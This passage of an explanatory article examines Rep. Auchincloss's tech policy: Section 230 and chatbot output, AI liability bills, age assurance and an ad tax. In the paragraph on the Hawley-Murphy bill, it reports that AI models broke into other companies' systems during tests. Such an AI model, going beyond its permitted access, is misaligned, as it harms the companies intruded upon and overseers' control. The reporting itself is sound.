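Judges have not settled the question, but recent rulings favor Auchincloss's position. As of February 2026, according to the Daily Journal article, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. The clearest decisions came on March 24, when a federal judge in northern California ruled on two lawsuits over fraudulent Facebook ads that scammers had used to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling.

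In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, had generated new text and images from the scammers' messages. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording, but it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam ads. The judge held that Section 230 barred their claims, because the scammers alone had written the falsehoods and the tools that spread them were neutral.

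The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 protects a model's verbatim copying but not the new material it generates. These are one trial judge's rulings on allegations, and other judges don't have to follow them. But together they distinguish generating from recommending, as Auchincloss does in referring to generative models.

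The disagreement over recommendations extends beyond the Third and Ninth Circuits. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) cites two 2025 rulings for Meta, by the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court. The New York judges warned that losing Section 230 protection for recommendations would expose platforms to nearly unlimited liability. Using AI to moderate posts is legally safer for now. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another northern California court found that a website kept its protection when it used AI for moderation, Crowell & Moring reported.

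Chatbot companies have mostly relied on legal defenses other than Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims over a chatbot's alleged harm to a minor proceed, finding it plausible that the company owed a duty of care. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not claimed Section 230 as a defense.

Starbuck's lawsuit against Google shows how the journalist comparison works in practice. He says that Google's chatbots invented a criminal record for him and placed him at the January 6 riot, and that they kept producing falsehoods after he complained repeatedly to the company, starting in December 2023. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice. It did not cite Section 230 as a ground for dismissal. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let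 the whole case go ahead (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She relied on ordinary defamation law and on Delaware's low bar for surviving a motion to dismiss, which requires only that the plaintiff could possibly win.

Adams did not decide whether Google is liable, but an earlier case suggests how Google might win. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit over false statements by ChatGPT, using the kind of rules that apply to newspapers, without any special immunity. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the chatbot's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it was neither negligent nor malicious.

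### Suing after the shield is gone

In March, the *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta had helped write the false ads. But that argument made their case one about false statements that had led people to buy securities, and a federal law bars many such suits when plaintiffs bring them as class actions under state law. The judge dismissed the case on that ground in June.

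Even without Section 230 immunity, a plaintiff needs a cause of action, and the Deepfake Liability Act doesn't create one. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would have to persuade a court that state law imposes a doctor's duties on a software company, or bring a different claim, such as product liability. Auchincloss's bill would not settle that question, so it would not by itself make a bot answerable "like a doctor".

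In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI could still make those arguments if Section 230 were repealed.

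Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley want to change liability directly. Their AI LEAD Act would allow product liability lawsuits under federal law when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused that system.

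On October 7, 2026, Lori Trahan, another Massachusetts Democrat in the House, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that their agents cause. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for instance by browsing websites or sending messages. A third party could be a business that never signed up for the product but whose records an agent deletes.

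Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill with harsher penalties. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The issue became pressing in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. In an August ruling, as Techdirt explained, the Ninth Circuit said that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". It can be hard to tell which person, and the Hawley-Murphy bill would address this by holding both the developer and the operator responsible.

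Auchincloss's clause would do little about such incidents. If an agent broke into a company's computers, the company would be suing over the intrusion, not over anything published, so Section 230 would not normally block the lawsuit.

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed moving in the other direction. Her bill would give AI developers immunity when licensed professionals use their products, provided the developers publish key information about how the systems work, PYMNTS reported. A developer that met this condition could claim immunity if a doctor relied on its tool and harmed a patient, but not if its chatbot advised the patient directly, which is the case Auchincloss raised at Harvard.

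## How does his view of social media shape his view of AI regulation?

Auchincloss complains that social media companies capture children's attention and sell it to advertisers, which he calls "attention fracking", and that Congress has let them. He makes much the same complaint about chatbots designed to be children's friends, and he wants Congress to act on AI sooner than it did on social media.

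In Question Everything's *Make A Quick Phone Call To Fix The Internet*, an interview from shortly before a House hearing on December 2, 2025, Auchincloss said that when he visits schools, he asks students to close their eyes and raise a hand if they wish TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat had never existed. He said most hands usually go up. He thinks students are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which many would be happier if nobody used the apps, but a student who quits alone loses touch with friends. That explanation is plausible, though a show of hands in front of a visiting congressman is weaker evidence than a survey.

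He blames the industry's lobbying for inaction in Congress. He also said that three "gatekeepers" have by far the most control over news and opinion: Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta; Elon Musk, who owns X; and the Chinese Communist Party. Deehan's *Auchincloss eyes new tech regs in Democratic reboot* reports that in the fall of 2025 Auchincloss told a Boston fundraiser that Democrats should make freedom from "digital dopamine merchants" one of their three main themes, along with middle-class economics and law and order.

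### A tax on digital advertising

On December 1, 2025, Auchincloss introduced three bills that he calls the UnAnxious Generation package, after Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that social media has degraded American childhood. He told Alter (2025), in *Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit*, that the package targets social media companies' legal immunity, the time teenagers spend on their apps, and their advertising money. The Deepfake Liability Act is the bill that addresses legal immunity.

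The *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) would impose a 50 percent tax on a company's annual receipts above $2.5 billion from hosting digital ads in the United States. A company that took in $10 billion from these ads would owe $3.75 billion. The Treasury would divide the proceeds equally among three trust funds. One would pay for individual tutoring in schools that receive federal aid for low-income students, and another for career and technical education. The third, for local journalism, would hold its money until Congress passed a separate tax credit for hiring local journalists or for small businesses that advertise in local news.

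Auchincloss said the tax was for "the major social media corporations", "not the recipe blogs". The threshold exempts the blogs, but the bill also covers search ads and sponsored shopping results. Google and Amazon would therefore pay the tax, as would a chatbot company that sold enough advertising.

In *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025), his office cites Harvard researchers who found that users under 18 generated nearly $11 billion in advertising revenue for six platforms in 2022. But the bill's tax would apply regardless of the viewer's age. It would take half of each additional dollar a large company earns from advertising, which would weaken the incentive to keep anyone scrolling. Because the tax falls on revenue, not profit, a company whose costs exceeded half its revenue could lose money by selling more ads. Companies would probably pass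 some of the tax on to advertisers, including small businesses.

The other two bills in the package have Republican co-sponsors. This one began with only a fellow Democrat, Maggie Goodlander of New Hampshire.

### How an app would learn a child's age

The third bill, the *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025), concerns age assurance, the methods apps and app stores use to estimate or check a user's age. Auchincloss wrote it with Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. Houchin told Alter that her daughter, at 13, had joined a social media platform without her parents' knowledge and exchanged messages with people she believed were other teenagers. When Houchin asked the platform to delete the account, it told her that her daughter was old enough to have one.

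Under the bill, an app store would ask users for their age when they open an account, and it could get a child's age from a parent. If the user or parent agreed, the store would then send apps an "age signal", an age category such as "minor" rather than a date of birth. The store would also have to let parents block apps.

The app's developer would have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether each user is an adult and to keep minors out of anything it reserves for adults. For most apps, relying on the signal would be enough. An app that the law restricts to adults, such as a pornography app, would have to block anyone whose signal marks them as a minor and do further checks before accepting a signal that marks someone as an adult. The FTC would enforce the rules, and app stores that made a good-faith effort would not be liable for wrong signals.

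The bill restricts advertising less than its publicity suggests. His office's *Reps. Auchincloss, Houchin introduce Bipartisan Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025) says it would prohibit the use of children's data for targeted advertising. The text bans ads based on a minor's activity across unrelated websites and apps but expressly allows ads based on activity within a developer's own apps. Instagram could still choose ads for a 14-year-old by tracking what she watches on Instagram.

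Privacy advocates worry that age checks make people hand over more personal information, and free-speech advocates worry that the checks keep people from lawful material. Auchincloss replied to both in *Families deserve a fair shot at protecting children online* (2026), published in The Hill on March 1. He wrote that a parent would set the age range once and that the signal would carry no other personal information. He contrasted this with the App Store Accountability Act, a rival bill that he says Meta is lobbying for. He wrote that it would make families use government IDs or face scans to identify themselves for each app and each update. He also noted that a court had blocked a similar Texas law, partly because it restricted protected speech.

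His privacy argument is sound for the signal itself. Developers could ask only for the minimum information they need, and they couldn't use the signal to work out a birthday. But the bill lets app stores use any "commercially reasonable" method to establish a user's age and doesn't rule out IDs or face scans, so a store that wanted more certainty than a parent's word could ask for them.

On speech, he mainly shows that the rival bill is worse than his own. His bill sets no minimum age for social media, but he also wants to raise the age in existing children's privacy law from 13 to 16. He intends that change to keep 14- and 15-year-olds off social media. If it did, it would cut them off from a great deal of lawful speech, no matter how little data the age check collected.

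But the higher age fits his diagnosis better. If students stay on Instagram because their friends are there, a parent who blocks it makes her own child the only one missing out, which he calls unfair. A common minimum age would apply to the friends too.

A House subcommittee sent the Parents Over Platforms Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by voice vote on December 11, 2025, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

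### A "Meta markup" and a verdict

On March 5, 2026, the committee held a markup (a meeting where members amend and vote on bills) on a different package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. Auchincloss called the session a "Meta markup". In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), he argued that the package's "actual knowledge" standard and its preemption of state law would nullify the rest of it.

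An actual knowledge standard generally means a company owes a child special protection only if it actually knows she is a child. Suppose an 11-year-old gives a false birth date, then follows her fifth-grade classmates and posts about her eleventh birthday. The company could say it never knew her age, and it would have a reason not to look. Auchincloss said a third of American children aged 10 to 12 use Instagram, although Meta claims that should be impossible. His bill would require developers to make an effort to find out a user's age and forbid them to willfully disregard signs of it.

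He warned that the package's preemption provisions would stop lawsuits against social media companies. Brookline, a town in his district, had joined a class action against Meta and others, which he said "would never have been possible" under the bill. His objection went further than the main Democratic one, which, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, was that the bill would limit states' ability to pass stronger laws. He also called the package Meta's reward for helping to pay for White House renovations and for building data centers in Louisiana, but gave no evidence of such a bargain. Committee chairman Brett Guthrie of Kentucky said Republicans had worked hard for a bipartisan bill and that failing to get one was no excuse for inaction. The package passed 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed.

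The Parents Over Platforms Act has its own broad preemption clause, which would bar states from enforcing any law or requirement "related to the provisions of this Act". States couldn't require stricter age checks in app stores, and a company sued for failing to verify ages might even argue that the clause blocks the claim. Auchincloss may think a strong federal rule can justify overriding state law when a weak one can't, but his clause would override stronger state laws too.

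On March 25 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their apps for children. Auchincloss and Houchin welcomed the verdict the same day, but warned of "the limits of litigation". In their *Joint statement from bipartisan Kids Online Safety Caucus co-chairs* (2026), they predicted that the companies would rewrite their terms of service and keep using Section 230 as a defense. They asked Congress to set 16 as the minimum age for being treated as an adult online, and to make apps liable if they ignore that limit. This is consistent with Auchincloss's defense of the Brookline suit, because a verdict can compensate people for past harm but doesn't set an age limit for every app.

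In June the committee's leaders agreed on a new version of the KIDS Act. It let states adopt stronger protections and did not preempt state AI laws, as POLITICO's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, and Auchincloss voted for it (Congressional Record, 2026).

The compromise dealt with his complaint about state laws, but it lacked a duty of care, a requirement that platforms design their products with children's safety in mind. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who want that duty, called the House package "dead on arrival" (Common Dreams, 2026). NetChoice, the technology industry group, also opposed the package, arguing instead that it treats legal speech as inherently harmful to children.

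### Chatbots as friends

Auchincloss linked social media and AI most directly on July 1, 2025, in All Rise News' *They fold like a cheap suit*. He compared Zuckerberg, who had been talking about chatbots as companions, to a "cartoon villain" and said, "I want my kids to have real friends." He thought AI in social media was the best place to begin regulation. At the March markup, he added that Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with young people.

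The KIDS Act would address part of this. The bill would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system and give them information about crisis hotlines, according to the summary on Voteview (2026), a site that tracks votes in Congress. Neither disclosure would stop a company from building an artificial friend for a ten-year-old. The *KIDS Act One Pager* from Guthrie's office says the bill would also ban deceptive professional advice, which overlaps with Auchincloss's concern about bots that act as doctors.

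His own age assurance bill has a gap because it covers an app only if the developer offers adults and minors different experiences or admits only adults. A companion app that treated a ten-year-old exactly like an adult would apparently fall outside it, unless another law, such as the KIDS Act, required the app to treat minors differently.

### State AI laws and rules by industry

Auchincloss gave the July interview as the Senate was about to pass President Trump's budget bill. An earlier version of the bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains, but senators removed that provision. Auchincloss called the provision "such a bad idea that even Republicans revolted". He also said that "over-regulating is not advised either", because the technology moves so fast.

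Auchincloss said on the *Regulating AI* podcast that he wanted rules for AI to be "industry specific", with different ones for schools, hospitals and banks. He accused the European Union of trying to be the world's "regulator-in-chief" while becoming "a desert of innovation". He also thought AI could support local news. The American Bazaar published an account of the episode in 2025, but he probably recorded it between July 2024, when he introduced his deepfake bill, and January 2025, because he spoke of reviving the bill in "this next Congress".

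His later proposals only partly follow this plan. Removing Section 230 protection from chatbot output would affect every industry at once, though the resulting lawsuits could still differ by industry, as his comparisons to a doctor and a journalist imply. His social media bills go further, because the advertising tax and the age rules would bind companies before anyone proved a particular harm in court.

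On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a new attempt at federal preemption that would override state laws on AI development for three years. ArcaMax listed four other members who joined them, including Houchin but not Auchincloss. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, the AI safety advocate who testified to the Senate in March, as saying that the draft turns a floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". Auchincloss made a similar objection to the first KIDS Act, but he appears to have taken no public position on this draft.

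### "Running faster than China"

On the same podcast, Auchincloss said the United States would beat China at AI by "running faster than China", not by playing "keep away". About a year later, he told *Question Everything* that technology lobbyists use China to resist any change to Section 230. He imitated them saying, "If you touch Section 230, America will lose to China." He said they make this argument to both parties, especially Republicans.

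The two views don't conflict when the subject is social media. A rule that makes Instagram remove forged nudes hardly affects whether American companies build better AI models than Chinese ones. He also sees TikTok as a channel for Chinese influence, so for him competition with China is itself a reason to regulate social media.

The two views are harder to reconcile on chatbot liability, because the companies that would face lawsuits include those he wants to develop AI faster. Google is both a defendant in a chatbot defamation case and a leading AI developer. If fear of lawsuits led such companies to delay or withhold useful products, that could be justified, and a product that people trust may spread faster in the end. But the lobbyists' argument is stronger here than it is for deepfakes on social media, and he can't rebut it with ridicule. Auchincloss would need to explain how much delay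 he would accept and which harms would justify it.

His party has moved toward his emphasis on regulating technology. Mesa (2026) reported in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that Democrats relied on skepticism about AI in the November midterms and will control the House and Senate from January 2027.

### Poulos, Palantir and the most powerful models

Auchincloss has said much less about AI systems than about the platforms that children use. On a Washington Post podcast on February 25, 2026, *AI is coming. Is there enough power to run it?*, he and the columnist Megan McArdle discussed data centers, their demand for energy, and how his views on AI had changed. None of his bills deals with data centers. He appears to have made no detailed public proposal on jobs lost to AI or on safety tests for frontier models, the most capable systems. He also doesn't appear to have said how seriously he takes the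 risk of an AI catastrophe.

Jason Poulos, the AI researcher who challenged Auchincloss in the September 2026 Democratic primary, made these subjects central to his campaign. Poulos told The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, that he ran because AI harms workers and concentrates wealth and power. In Fig City News' *Jason Poulos challenges Auchincloss in MA-4 primary, warns AI is displacing workers*, he pointed to Oracle, a software company that had laid off tens of thousands of employees while moving money into AI data centers. He said Congress wasn't doing enough and called for "large structural changes to create a floor for workers".

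In *A Federal AI Authority*, Poulos also proposed a regulator modeled partly on the EU system that Auchincloss had criticized. The most powerful models would need its approval before release, as would high-risk systems in fields such as health care. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. The regulator could refuse approval, attach conditions or withdraw a system already in use.

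That plan would require a company to show that a medical chatbot was safe before patients could use it, while under Auchincloss's approach the company could release it and patients could sue if it harmed them. His approach doesn't make every useful product wait for an agency, and courts can apply it to products nobody has foreseen. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable victim, proof of what caused the harm and a company that can pay. Those conditions often hold for bad medical advice but might not if a frontier model helped someone start an epidemic, so Poulos's plan is better suited to the largest risks.

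Auchincloss also faced criticism because his campaign accepted about $25,000 in donations linked to Palantir, including $7,000 from its chief executive, Alex Karp. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to the military and other government agencies. Opponents of the donations demonstrated outside Auchincloss's office in Newton. Poulos promised on his ActBlue fundraising page, *Challenge the Democratic Establishment*, never to take money from corporate, cryptocurrency or AI political action committees.

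The donations don't show that Palantir influenced his positions. His bills would barely affect the company, though, because its main business is neither hosting the public's posts nor selling ads. The bills focus on consumer technology and hardly address the government's own use of AI.

Auchincloss won the primary easily, but the result is weak evidence of which approach to AI voters preferred, because Poulos also ran on Medicare for All and was a first-time candidate challenging an incumbent.
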